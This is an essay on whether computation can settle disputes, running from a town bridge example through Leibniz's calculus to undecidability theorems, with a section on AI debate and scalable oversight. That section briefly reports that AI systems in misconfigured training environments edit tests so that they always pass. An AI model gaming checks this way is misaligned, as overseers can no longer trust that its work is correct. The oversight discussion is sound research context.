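# Can disagreements be settled by computation? From Leibniz's calculus to AI debate

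## What would it take for a calculation to settle a disagreement?

In the seventeenth century, the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz proposed a symbolic language in which two people who disagreed could calculate which of them was right. Logicians, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have since built procedures that do parts of this job, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, formulas that turn evidence into a probability, and rules that turn votes into a decision. The latest attempt is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, decides which is right.

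How much such a procedure can settle depends largely on what people disagree about. A public dispute usually contains several disagreements of different kinds, and a calculation that settles one can leave the rest unresolved.

### One bridge, four disagreements

An American town council might be evenly split over whether to close an old steel bridge before winter or keep it open.

Part of their quarrel concerns what follows from premises that everyone accepts. An engineer has measured the girders, and nobody contests the measurements. To decide which trucks the bridge can carry, engineers compute a rating factor, which the Florida Department of Transportation's *Load Rating Manual* (2017) gives as capacity minus dead load, divided by live load. The dead load is the weight of the bridge itself, and the live load is what the traffic adds. Suppose the weakest girder can bear 120 units of load,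 the bridge's own weight takes up 75, and a truck of the full legal weight, 36 tons, adds 50. The rating factor is then (120 − 75) / 50 = 0.9. According to the Federal Highway Administration, a factor below 1 for the maximum permissible load means that the bridge can no longer carry the full legal load and its owner must restrict truck weights. The limit here would be 0.9 × 36, or 32.4 tons. A councillor who doubts this can redo the calculation by hand, and if she gets a different number, she and the engineer can check each step until they find the error. Under this result, the bridge stays open to all but the heaviest trucks.

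The council also disagrees about a question of fact, whether corrosion inside the joints has weakened the bridge in a way the measurements missed. Two engineers testify. They start from different priors, the probabilities they give to hidden corrosion before seeing new evidence. One has opened up many bridges of this make and puts the chance at 1 in 100. The other once watched such a bridge fail and puts it at 1 in 10. A scan then gives a bad reading, and both accept that a bad reading is ten times as likely with corrosion as without. The first engineer's probability rises to about 9 per cent and the second's to about 53 per cent, and neither has made a mistake. Further tests might bring them together, but the town has paid for only one scan and winter is near.

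The council and its contractor also disagree about who should pay for repairs. Trucks much heavier than the designers expected have cracked the deck, and the maintenance contract obliges the contractor to repair "ordinary wear". Both sides agree about the cracks and the trucks, but not about whether to call the damage ordinary wear. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. His standard example, from William James, is of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. His friends argue over whether he goes round the squirrel, but once they separate two senses of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers's test for such cases is to ban the disputed word and ask the parties to state what they still disagree about. Banning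 "ordinary wear" will not help the council, because who pays depends on what those words mean in the contract. Chalmers notes that words matter in this way in contracts, laws and promises. He also denies that his test is wholly mechanical, so even sorting disagreements into kinds takes judgment.

Suppose, finally, that the council agrees on all the facts. Closing the bridge would prevent an expected 0.4 deaths over ten years and would cost the town $5 million in longer journeys and lost trade. The U.S. Department of Transportation values one prevented death at $14.2 million in analyses that use 2025 as their base year. At that figure, the benefit of closure is $5.68 million, which is more than the cost, so the bridge should close. A councillor who values a prevented death at half as much would put the benefit at $2.84 million and keep the bridge open. The choice of figure is a value-laden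 premise, which means it is about what matters or what ought to be done, and not only about the facts.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* recounts his main example, a wage dispute in which a union and a company may disagree about how far the cost of living has risen and how much the company can afford. The dispute ends if they come to want the same thing, even with some of the facts still open, but it continues if they agree on all the facts and still want different things. Stevenson also held that moral judgments consist at least partly of attitudes, which other philosophers dispute. The council has a problem whoever is right about that, because even if there is a true answer to how much inconvenience a life is worth, its two halves have no way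 to measure it that both would trust.

### Four conditions

A calculation can settle a dispute when the parties agree on a precise statement of the question, they accept the same premises, the procedure finishes, and they can check the result. The load rating meets all four conditions, while each of the other arguments about the bridge fails at least one.

**The two sides need a shared, precise statement of the question.** A machine can only work on a question in exact terms, which ordinary language seldom supplies. Formalisation means restating a question or argument in a language with exact rules. Baseball recently did this on a small scale with the strike zone, the area above home plate that a pitch must cross to count as a strike if the batter lets it pass. Since 1996, according to FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here’s How*, the top of the zone had been defined as midway between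 the batter's shoulders and the top of his uniform pants. In 2026 Major League Baseball began to let players appeal an umpire's call to a ball-tracking system, which needed a numerical definition. The zone is now a flat rectangle over the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide, with its top at 53.5 per cent of the batter's height and its bottom at 27 per cent.

The league had to go beyond the old rule to get those numbers. According to its guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), the rulebook describes a three-dimensional box, and the league tried one, but curving pitches nicked its edges and the calls were inconsistent. The league also tried a zone at the front of the plate, but slow curveballs that clipped the front edge and landed in the dirt then counted as strikes, "even though no one who watches baseball would agree". So officials moved the zone until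 the calls looked right. *Automated Balls and Strikes*, by the umpire-grading site Umpire Scorecards, treats the outcome as "a formal redefinition of what a strike is", which seems correct. The old question had no exact answer for a borderline pitch, and the system measures something the league chose to put in its place. People had to accept that substitution before a measurement could settle a disagreement about a pitch.

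A valid calculation can settle a disagreement only if both sides accept its premises, because anyone who dislikes the conclusion can keep the logic and give up a premise. In 1985, the philosopher Robert Fogelin made a stronger claim about argument in general. *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement* (Melchior, 2024) quotes him as saying that argument appeals to "a shared background of beliefs and preferences" and becomes pointless without it. Even unbiased, consistent and rigorous people can disagree when their underlying principles clash.

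Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, rejects this, arguing that people need to share certain commitments and skills concerning how to argue, but no beliefs about the topic. She may well be right about conversation, where people can discover common premises as they go along. But a calculation cannot begin until someone has fixed its inputs. It can still show people who do not share premises where they disagree. The two engineers, who had been arguing about whether the bridge was safe, can now trace their whole disagreement to the gap between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

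**A procedure that finishes.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists four requirements for what logicians call an effective, or mechanical, method. It has a finite number of exact instructions, it produces the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error, a person could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil, and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity. A decision procedure is a mechanical method that always stops and gives the right yes or no answer to every question of a given kind.

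A procedure that could settle a disagreement in principle may take too long to settle it in practice. Chalmers mentions a pointless dispute that is not verbal, over whether the number of odd digits among the first 10<sup>100</sup> digits of pi is odd or even. The question is precise, nobody disputes the premises, and counting would answer it, but there are far more digits to count than there are atoms in the observable universe. Two people who disagreed about it would have a procedure that eventually stops, but they would never see the answer. A procedure that stops in March has much the same defect for the town.

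**A result the parties can check.** The British Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches, because its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing. The question was precise enough, and the computer completed the calculation. But Horizon had bugs, and a shortfall on the screen did not always correspond to missing cash. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal heard 42 appeals and quashed the convictions of 39 people. The judges found that the Post Office knew of serious doubts about Horizon but kept insisting that it was reliable. They also found that its failure to investigate and disclose problems prevented the defendants from challenging the data effectively. The Post Office treated the shortfall as proof of a loss and left the accused to show that there had been none. Every successful prosecution then made the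 system look more reliable. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concluded that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that the Post Office had wrongly held many thousands responsible for illusory losses.

People can have a calculation checked without doing the sums themselves. Most councillors could not rate a bridge, but each side can hire an engineer who can, and give that engineer the measurements. The sub-postmasters had no way to get an equivalent check.

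### What "settled" can mean

People call a dispute settled when someone has found the true answer, when the parties have come to agree, or when the parties have accepted a ruling and stopped. Often one of these happens without the others.

When all four conditions hold, the parties have good reason to agree, since each can retrace the steps to the same result. Whether that result is true depends on the premises. If the engineer measured the wrong girder and nobody noticed, everyone would agree on a false rating. Parties can also end a disagreement without finding an answer if both sides suspend judgment, a reply to Fogelin that Melchior attributes to Andrew Lugg and Richard Feldman. The two engineers might jointly tell the council that nobody knows how bad the corrosion is, but the council would still have to decide whether to open or close the bridge.

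It may need a ruling for that. In arbitration, a third party decides a dispute on terms the parties accepted beforehand, which can work even where nobody can establish the truth. When baseball's system cannot track a pitch, which happened four times in 88,534 during the 2025 spring trial, the umpire's original call stands. The town could likewise send the "ordinary wear" clause to an arbitrator and put the closure to a vote. Neither step would show that anyone had been right, and the losers might still think they had the better case, but the road would be either open or closed by December. The risk is that people assume a dispute was decided correctly because it is over. Some of the Horizon prosecutions, for example, ended with guilty pleas, and the convictions stood for years.

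### The same problem with stronger AI systems

People who supervise advanced AI face a problem much like the council's, except that the AI whose work they must judge may know more than they do. Scalable oversight means methods that people or weaker AI systems use to supervise more capable ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites an early definition, from 2016, which concerned making good use of limited human oversight. A 2022 definition emphasized systems that might outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills.

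Developers can reward an AI system for being right when a program can check the answer, as with a numerical solution or a formal proof. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks where no program can do this. In a social science project, for example, an AI agent works from incomplete instructions and makes many choices that each look plausible, and even an expert would find the finished work very hard to judge directly. The supervisor may have no precise question, no result she can check, and too little time. Her ruling must be correct as well as final, because training turns it into a reward, and a system rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them. Li and colleagues note that in slightly misconfigured training environments for software, AI systems often edit the tests so that they always pass.

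In AI debate, one proposed method, each debater challenges flaws in the other's argument until the dispute comes down to a point small enough for a weaker judge to decide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists debate among the main approaches to scalable oversight but cautions that these approaches might not scale to superhuman systems. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there was no documented case as of October 2026 of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

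## What did Leibniz propose, and where did he see its limits?

Leibniz wanted a way of writing down thoughts that would let people check an argument as they check a sum. He later recalled that the idea came to him at eighteen, while he was writing a short book called *On the Art of Combinations*. He worked on the plan for most of his life, and when he died in 1716 he left nearly all of his logic in unpublished drafts.

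Two earlier thinkers had supplied parts of the idea. Ramon Llull, a thirteenth-century Majorcan philosopher, wrote letters standing for attributes of God on concentric paper wheels and turned them to produce combinations, which he hoped to use to convert non-Christians by argument. A person still had to judge which combinations were true. *The Logic of Leibniz* (Couturat, 2012; first published in French in 1901) quotes a letter from the early 1670s in which Leibniz wrote that Llull had practised the art of combinations without seeing very deeply into it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that reasoning is reckoning, in which people add and subtract names much as they do numbers.

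Leibniz agreed with Hobbes that reasoning is a kind of reckoning, but rejected his view that truths are arbitrary because people derive them from definitions they choose. If Hobbes were right, a calculation could show two people only what their own conventions implied. In a dialogue of August 1677, Leibniz replied that people can choose their signs but not how the things those signs stand for are related. For example, ten is still divisible by five when it is written in binary as 1010.

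### A notation and a calculus

The first part of the plan was the *characteristica universalis*, or universal characteristic, a system of written signs that stand directly for ideas rather than words. Leibniz found most existing signs of this kind inadequate because people could not reason with them as they do with numerals and algebra. Egyptian hieroglyphs and chemists' symbols, for example, could only represent things. When his friend Tschirnhaus, a mathematician, complained in 1678 that new notations only make the sciences harder, Leibniz answered that people could have said the same about replacing Roman numerals with Arabic ones, which make multiplication much easier. He wanted the sign for a complex idea to consist of the signs for its parts, so that a reader could see from the sign what the idea contained. This meant finding the simplest concepts, which he called the alphabet of human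 thoughts.

The second part was the *calculus ratiocinator*, a set of rules for transforming the signs. A person could use these rules to get from premises to conclusion without thinking about what the signs meant, and any fallacy would show up as a mistake in the calculation.

Leibniz also wanted people to be able to test a result without repeating the work, as they could in arithmetic with the old trick of casting out nines. To check that 23 × 17 = 391, one adds the digits of each number until a single digit remains. This turns 23 into 5 and 17 into 8, and 5 × 8 is 40, which becomes 4. The digits of 391 also reduce to 4, so the answer passes, while a wrong answer of 381 reduces to 3 and fails. The trick misses some errors (319 would pass too), but it is quick and anyone can do it. According to Couturat, Leibniz thought he could devise similar tests for logical calculations.

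In his most famous lines, Leibniz wrote that when controversies then arose, there would be "no more reason for dispute between two philosophers than between two calculators". They would need only to take up their pens, sit down at their abacuses, call in a friend if they liked, and say, "Let us calculate!" Modern accounts give this passage various dates and addressees, probably because Leibniz wrote several versions of it. The version quoted here comes from a draft on the universal science, not a letter, and Couturat gives no date for it. He lists several similar passages, including one in a 1678 letter to the jurist Vincent Placcius and one in a letter to the Duke of Hanover from about 1690.

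In at least one version, Leibniz promised less, as the philosopher Marcelo Dascal notes in *Leibniz's two-pronged dialectic*. The calculus would end only "that part of a controversy that can be determined from the data", and it left aside agreement about words. Those limits would exclude much of the quarrel over the bridge, including the hidden corrosion and the meaning of "ordinary wear". In 1686 Leibniz also exempted the mysteries of revealed religion, arguing that nobody can fully analyse the terms believers use to express them.

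Even within those bounds, the plan required enormous preparation, because someone had to analyze concepts into their parts before signs could show what they contained. Couturat explains that the notation therefore went together with an encyclopedia of all human knowledge, arranged in logical order from definitions of the simplest terms. Leibniz collected many definitions but never reduced them to an alphabet of simple concepts, and Dascal knows of no attempt by him, even a fragmentary one, to settle an actual controversy by this method. The plan also faced a difficulty in principle, since the parties would have to accept the encyclopedia's definitions before they could calculate, and philosophers often disagree about such definitions.

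### Numbers for concepts

In April 1679, Leibniz tried out a small version of the calculus with whole numbers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz* gives his example. If "animal" is assigned 2 and "rational" 3, then "man", which he defined as "rational animal", gets 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplying the numbers combines the concepts, so division tests whether one concept contains another. "Every man is an animal" is true because 6 is divisible by 2, but "Every animal is a man" is false because 2 is not divisible by 6.

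Leibniz had trouble with statements containing "some" and "no". He first supposed that some S is P when either term's number divides the other's. "No S is P" is the opposite, so it would have to be true when neither number divides the other. The numbers for "animal" and "rational" are 2 and 3, and neither divides the other, so on this rule no animal is rational. Yet on the same numbers every man is both rational and an animal.

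The trouble is that a single number records only what a concept includes. Any two numbers can be multiplied together, so if "stone" were 5, nothing in the arithmetic would show that an animal cannot be a stone but can be rational. Leibniz's solution was to give each concept a pair of numbers, one marked plus and one marked minus. In effect, the plus number lists what the concept includes and the minus number lists what it rules out. The two numbers in a pair may not share a divisor (other than 1), because a concept that included and ruled out the same thing would contradict itself. The rules for the four standard kinds of statement are then as follows:

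- "Every S is P" is true if the plus number of S is divisible by the plus number of P, and the minus number of S by the minus number of P.
- "No S is P" is true if the plus number of either concept shares a divisor with the minus number of the other.
- "Some S is P" is true if "No S is P" is false.
- "Some S is not P" is true if "Every S is P" is false.

An inference is valid if every choice of numbers that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true.

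Consider the syllogism "No animal is a stone; every man is an animal; therefore no man is a stone." Let 2 now stand for "living", 3 for "rational" and 5 for "mineral". An animal is living and not mineral, so its pair is (+2, −5). A man is also rational, so his pair is (+6, −5). A stone is mineral, and if none of the properties it lacks matter here, its pair is (+5, −1). The first premise is true because the minus number of "animal" and the plus number of "stone" share the divisor 5. The second is true because the numbers for "man", 6 and 5, are divisible by those for "animal", 2 and 5. The conclusion is true because the minus number of "man" is also 5.

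The inference works whatever numbers one starts with, though one set of numbers doesn't prove this. If every man is an animal, each number for "animal" divides the matching number for "man", so any divisor that "animal" shares with "stone" also divides a number for "man". A single counterexample is enough to expose a bad inference. Suppose someone argues that every man is an animal and every horse is an animal, so every man is a horse. If "horse" is (+14, −5), both premises are true, but the conclusion is false because 6 is not divisible by 14.

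In 1951 the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz showed that these rules correctly determine whether each traditional syllogism is valid. So for this small family of arguments, Leibniz had found the method he was looking for, one that lets two people settle by arithmetic whether a conclusion follows.

Leibniz could not extend the scheme to negative concepts such as "not-man". A thing can fail to be a man by lacking just one of a man's features, and a pair of numbers cannot express "at least one of these is missing". Swapping the numbers for man, (+6, −5), gives (+5, −6), which describes something mineral that is neither living nor rational. That excludes horses, which are also not men. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians solved the problem only in the late twentieth century.

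Leibniz apparently hoped that people would one day discover the true number of every concept and could then calculate whether any statement was true. His papers of April 1679 had the more modest aim of testing whether one statement follows from others. In his example, "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, so "human" is 2 × 3 = 6. Somebody who doubts that human beings are rational will not accept the 3, and dividing 6 by 3 gives her no reason to change her mind.

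Over the next decade, he replaced the numbers with letters and worked out an algebra of concepts. Later scholars pieced his drafts together and found that, with one principle added, they amount to the algebra that George Boole developed in the nineteenth century, an early part of modern logic. Couturat, who published many of the drafts in 1903, had concluded that Leibniz's logic largely failed, a judgment that now looks too harsh.

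### A proof of who should be king

Ten years before the number scheme, Leibniz had tried to settle a political dispute by proof. In 1668 John II Casimir, king of Poland and Lithuania, abdicated, and the nobility had to elect a successor. One of the four leading candidates was a German prince, Duke Philip William of Neuburg. Leibniz was twenty-two, and his patron, Baron Boineburg, was working for the duke. Leibniz wrote a tract under the name of an invented Lithuanian, Georgius Ulicovius. He argued as a geometer would, proving one proposition after another until he concluded that the Poles should elect Neuburg.

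In June 1669 they elected Michał Wiśniowiecki, a nobleman from their own country. Sopiński's (2017) study of the tract and the election, *Logika w służbie polityki*, has the word "(non-)influence" in its title.

Even a flawless chain of proofs would probably have moved few of the electors. Any premise about what kind of king a country needs depends on values, so the supporters of another candidate could start from a different premise and prove a different result. Had the electors known who the author was, they would also have had good reason to be suspicious, since he had the conclusion before he had the premises. In *The Specimen Demonstrationum Politicarum Pro Eligendo Rege Polonorum*, Griard traces a shift in the work from chained demonstrations to a procedure for appraising a decision. Such a procedure seems closer to what an elector needs, because each candidate had something in his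 favour and the electors had to judge how much it counted.

### An analysis that never ends

Leibniz later found a deeper reason why calculation could not settle most disputes about facts. He held that in every true statement, the concept of the subject already contains the predicate, as "man" contains "animal". To prove the statement, one analyses the subject until the predicate appears. For necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic, this takes a finite number of steps. In papers from the later 1680s, Leibniz concluded that the analysis never ends for contingent truths, those that could have been otherwise, such as that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. Caesar's decision depended on his circumstances, those depended on earlier events, and so on through the whole history of the universe.

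Leibniz compared the two kinds of truth to two kinds of ratio. To find the longest length that fits exactly into two rods, one subtracts the shorter rod from the longer as many times as possible, then subtracts the remainder from the shorter rod in the same way, and so on until nothing is left. If the rods are 15 and 6 inches long, subtracting 6 twice from 15 leaves 3, which goes into 6 exactly, so the answer is 3 inches. With the side and diagonal of a square, every step leaves a remainder, so the process never ends.

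Mathematicians can still prove things about the diagonal by showing how the remainders shrink. Leibniz thought that no human could do even this for a contingent truth. In his view, God knows such truths by seeing the whole of their endless analysis at once.

By Leibniz's own account, the calculus would never finish working out the kind of contingent fact that people argue about in courts and town councils. His argument depends on his theory of concepts, which few philosophers now accept, and it is separate from the twentieth-century theorems about what no mechanical procedure can decide. Even without that theory, Leibniz faced a practical problem because people have to learn contingent facts from evidence, which is usually incomplete.

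### Reasons to be weighed

Leibniz had trained as a lawyer, and lawyers were used to reaching decisions without proof. They relied in part on presumptions, conclusions that a court accepts until someone shows otherwise. For instance, courts have long presumed that a married woman's husband is the father of her child. Presumption is an early form of what logicians now call defeasible reasoning, in which a justified conclusion can be withdrawn when new information arrives.

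His first attempt to measure uncertainty also came from law. *Leibniz's Dual Concept of Probability* (Eisner, 2022) describes the dissertation on conditional rights in Roman law that Leibniz submitted in 1665, at nineteen. Suppose a man promises to pay John money if a ship returns from Asia. While the ship is at sea, John has more than no right to the money but less than a full right, and Leibniz compared his position to a fraction between 0 and 1. He could not say which fraction, but he could rank some cases. Other things being equal, John has a better claim if the money is due when either of two ships returns than if it depends on one, and a worse claim if both must return. Leibniz did not yet know that Blaise Pascal and Christiaan Huygens had begun to calculate such fractions for games of chance.

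More than thirty years later, he was still looking for the method. He wrote to Thomas Burnett in 1697 that people rightly say reasons should be weighed and not counted, but that nobody had yet provided the balance to weigh them with. He called this one of the greatest defects of logic and said that if God gave him life and health, he would make providing that balance his main business.

In a little-known text that Dascal quotes at length in *The Balance of Reason*, Leibniz compares judging a question to using a pair of scales. The user must check that the scales are level when empty, that the weights are genuine, and that none is missing. A judge must likewise examine every proposition before admitting it and leave out nothing on either side. The judge must also make sure nobody repeats the same point in different words. This explains much of the rule about weighing and counting, since an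 argument stated in three ways is still only one reason. A conclusion can be no stronger than its weakest premise. Leibniz thought a balance that did all this precisely would be worth more than the art of making gold.

The same rule set him against the casuists, moral theologians who judged how probable an opinion was by the number and reputation of the learned men who held it. Leibniz thought probability was a relation between a claim and the evidence, which depended on the nature of the case and what people knew about it. Eisner stresses that Leibniz thought people could prove such relations. In January 1678 Leibniz wrote that even when both sides have only presumptions and conjectures, people can determine which side is more probable in the given circumstances. This would prove which side a prudent person should take, though not what had happened, and two people with the same evidence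 ought to reach the same conclusion.

To get numbers, Leibniz relied on the principle that equal possibilities should get equal shares. In a draft of 1678, he applied it to a problem that Pascal and Pierre de Fermat had discussed, which was how to divide the pot when two gamblers have to stop before either has won. Suppose each has put in 32 coins, the chances in every round are even, and the first player needs one more win while the second needs two. Two more rounds would decide the game, and they could go in four equally likely ways. The first player wins in three of them, so he should get three quarters of the pot, or 48 of the 64 coins.

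That works because a game is already divided into equally possible outcomes. A witness's testimony is not, and Leibniz never found a general way to divide up the possibilities in a legal case. He could have told the two bridge engineers that one of their starting figures may fit their shared evidence better, but not how to find out which. In his *Theodicy* of 1710, he wrote that the art of judging by probable reasons was still not well established and that logicians had little beyond the art of judging demonstrations.

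### Did Leibniz believe in two kinds of reason?

Scholars disagree about whether Leibniz meant the balance to become another calculation. Dascal argues that Leibniz recognised two kinds of rationality. The "hard" kind is modelled on mathematics and seeks certainty through exact definitions and deduction. The "soft" kind is for when people must act on imprecise or uncertain information. Dascal places weighing reasons in the soft kind, and thinks it differs from computing because people can rarely give a reason an exact weight that holds in every context. In soft reasoning, good reasons incline a person towards a conclusion, but she can reject it without contradicting herself.

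Heinrich Schepers, a longtime editor of Leibniz's papers, objected. As Dascal reports the exchange, Schepers accepted that both ways of handling controversies appear in the texts, but held that Leibniz relied on only one rationality, the hard one, and used it differently in different contexts. Dascal replied that the difference exists even in the foundations of Leibniz's metaphysics, where he finds two principles that cannot be reduced to each other.

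If weighing reasons is unfinished calculation, people who can only weigh them today might one day compute the answer, but if it is a different activity, some disputes will always need a person's judgment, however good the notation becomes.

Leibniz's writings on probability strongly support Schepers. Leibniz wanted the reasons weighed precisely, and in the *New Essays*, his reply to John Locke, he insisted that people must use the ordinary logic of necessary truths to demonstrate how probable an inference is. He seems to have expected the weighing to produce numbers. Eisner likewise thinks Leibniz understood probability as a kind of logic, which is objective even though it concerns what people know.

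Dascal's best evidence comes from how Leibniz dealt with real controversies. In 1680 Leibniz wrote up a conversation with Duke Johann Friedrich of Hanover about a method that might help reunite the Catholic and Protestant churches. He presented it as confidently as his calculus, as a sure way to reach a conclusion nobody could object to, but it uses no symbols. A moderator writes down the arguments of both sides in order, briefly and completely, and so fairly that a reader cannot tell which side he favours. He may not decide who is right or try to reconcile the parties.

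Dascal admits his evidence is not conclusive, and a defender of Schepers could argue that Leibniz used the method of 1680 only because the better one was not ready. That is possible, since Leibniz kept hoping for an exact balance into old age. But better tools would not have removed his exemption for revealed religion, because he thought a mystery people could analyse completely would no longer be a mystery. He left the verdict on the quarrel between the churches to any reader with common sense.

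## What do the undecidability theorems rule out?

Leibniz's number rules handled only four forms of statement, such as "Every S is P", and most arguments need more than that. For example, "There is someone whom every councillor trusts" does not follow from "Every councillor trusts someone", since each councillor might trust only herself, but the old syllogisms cannot express the difference. In 1879 the German mathematician Gottlob Frege published a notation that can. It has signs for relations between things, and its signs for "every" and "some" can be nested in either order. Frege also gave rules for deriving one formula from another using only the shapes of the signs, much as Leibniz had wanted.

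Logicians now mostly use a part of Frege's system called first-order logic, in which "every" and "some" range over individual things, such as people or numbers, but not over their properties.

### Hilbert's decision problem

A first-order formula is valid if it is true no matter what objects it is about and what its relation symbols stand for. A conclusion follows from some premises exactly when the formula "if these premises, then this conclusion" is valid. In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that decides whether any given formula is valid, a problem known as the *Entscheidungsproblem*. Such a procedure would have let any two people determine whether the conclusion of any first-order argument follows from its premises.

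Half of it already seemed within reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, the main theorem of Gödel's 1929 dissertation was the completeness theorem for first-order logic, which implies that every valid formula has a proof. A machine can therefore go through all possible strings of signs, shortest first, and test whether each one is a proof of a given formula. If the formula is valid, the machine will eventually find a proof. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing this test with a test for whether a proof exists. Proof checkers can test mechanically whether a given text is a proof, but in systems of any power there is usually no mechanical way to tell whether a formula has one.

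If the formula is invalid, the search never ends, and after a million steps nobody can tell whether the proof is impossible or just long. Looking for a counterexample at the same time can help. It works for the councillors, because a council of two who each trust only themselves is a counterexample. But some invalid arguments have only infinite counterexamples. One example is the argument that if every employee has a boss, and your boss's boss is also your boss, then somebody is their own boss. In any finite company the conclusion is true, because the chain of bosses must come back to someone it has already passed. In an infinite company the chain could go up forever, so the argument is invalid. A machine that tried companies of one employee, then two, then three would never find the counterexample.

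A cleverer method might still have existed. In 1936 Alonzo Church in Princeton and Alan Turing in Cambridge independently proved that it does not.

### Why no program can predict every program

To prove that no mechanical method exists, Church and Turing first had to define "mechanical method" exactly. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) imagined a machine with a finite number of internal conditions and a paper tape divided into squares. The machine reads one square at a time. Depending on the symbol and its condition, it can write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its condition. Turing argued that these operations include all those that people use to compute a number. Church's definition was very different, but Turing showed that the two were equivalent.

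Turing then turned each machine's instructions into a whole number, as Leibniz had tried to do with concepts. A simple machine that prints alternating 0s and 1s forever gets a number with 47 digits. Since the instructions are now a string of symbols, another machine can take them as input. Turing described a universal machine that can read and carry out any other machine's instructions.

The best-known result of this kind is the halting theorem. No program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. The proof takes a few steps:

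1. Suppose someone has written a program called Checker. Given the text of any program and an input, Checker always finishes and correctly prints either "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use Checker to write another program, Contrary. Given the text of a program, Contrary runs Checker to find out what that program does when its input is its own text.
3. If Checker prints "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker prints "runs forever", Contrary stops.
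4. Now run Contrary on its own text. If Checker prints "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if Checker prints "runs forever", Contrary stops.
5. Checker is wrong about Contrary in both cases, so nobody can have written a Checker that is always right.

Turing's own version concerned machines that keep printing digits forever, and later writers restated it in terms of stopping.

First-order validity is undecidable because a procedure for deciding it could also be used to decide whether any given program stops, which no program can do. For any program, one can write a first-order formula that means "if the machine starts like this and always moves by these rules, then at some moment it stops". The formula needs only relations such as "at moment t, square x holds a 1". If the program stops after 40 moves, the state of the tape at each moment can be derived from the one before, up to the moment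 when it stops, so the formula is valid. If the program runs forever, its run makes the "if" part true and the "then" part false, so the formula is invalid.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

Validity concerns what is true of everything, but mathematicians also want to know what is true of particular things, such as the whole numbers, and for that they need axioms. In 1931 Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states it, any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove.

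Each condition matters. A consistent system never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent one proves every statement, so it leaves no truth unproved. In a formal system, a machine can recognise the axioms and check each step. Without that condition, one could take every truth of arithmetic as an axiom, but no machine could then recognise the axioms. According to notes on the theorem from the University of Birmingham, popular accounts often state it incorrectly. The notes give Gödel's original version, which requires a somewhat stronger condition than consistency. The American logician J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough.

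The halting theorem gives a quick way to see why something like this must be true. Because programs can be coded as numbers, "program p never stops" can be restated as a claim about arithmetic. Suppose a system proved or disproved every such claim and never got one wrong. To find out whether p stops, one could list the system's proofs until an answer turned up, and one always would. That would be a Checker, which cannot exist. So for some program that never stops, the system has no proof that it never stops. (This shortcut assumes that the system proves nothing false about programs, which is more than Rosser needed.)

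By Gödel's second theorem, such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Two mathematicians who worry that their shared axioms might lead to a contradiction therefore cannot rule one out by reasoning from those axioms alone. They can add the system's consistency as a new axiom, but the enlarged system cannot prove its own consistency either.

### Where the calculation always finishes

Several useful languages do have decision procedures. The simplest is propositional logic, which combines whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". To test a formula, one tries every combination of true and false for its basic statements. A formula with three basic statements has eight combinations, so two people can check it by hand.

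In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger, a student in Warsaw, found a decision procedure for statements about whole numbers that use addition but do not multiply one unknown by another. One such statement is that 3-cent and 5-cent stamps can make up every amount from 8 cents upwards. It needs only addition, because three times a number n is n + n + n. Presburger's method shows that the statement is true. People can also see this without the method, because 8 is 3 + 5, 9 is 3 + 3 + 3, 10 is 5 + 5, and adding 3-cent stamps to these gives every larger amount.

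The Polish logician Alfred Tarski did the same for real numbers, with both addition and multiplication. His method removes the phrases "there is" and "for every" one at a time. For example, schoolchildren learn that there is a real number x for which x² + bx + c = 0 exactly when b² is at least 4c, so the first statement can be replaced by the second, which doesn't contain x. Since coordinates turn points into numbers, the method also decides the theorems of elementary geometry. Checking the bridge's load rating is an easy problem of this type because it only requires comparing two numbers.

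Adding multiplication to Presburger's language makes the truths of whole-number arithmetic undecidable. With both addition and multiplication, a single whole number can encode the entire run of a program, so a decision procedure would again yield a Checker. Tarski's language for the real numbers also has multiplication, but its truths are decidable. It has no way to single out the whole numbers among the real ones, so it cannot express claims about programs in this way. Neither theory contradicts Gödel's theorem, because neither includes enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply.

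### A procedure that finishes too late

A decision procedure must eventually stop, but the definition doesn't limit how long it takes. Testing a propositional formula with 100 basic statements by trying every combination of true and false takes about 10<sup>30</sup> checks.

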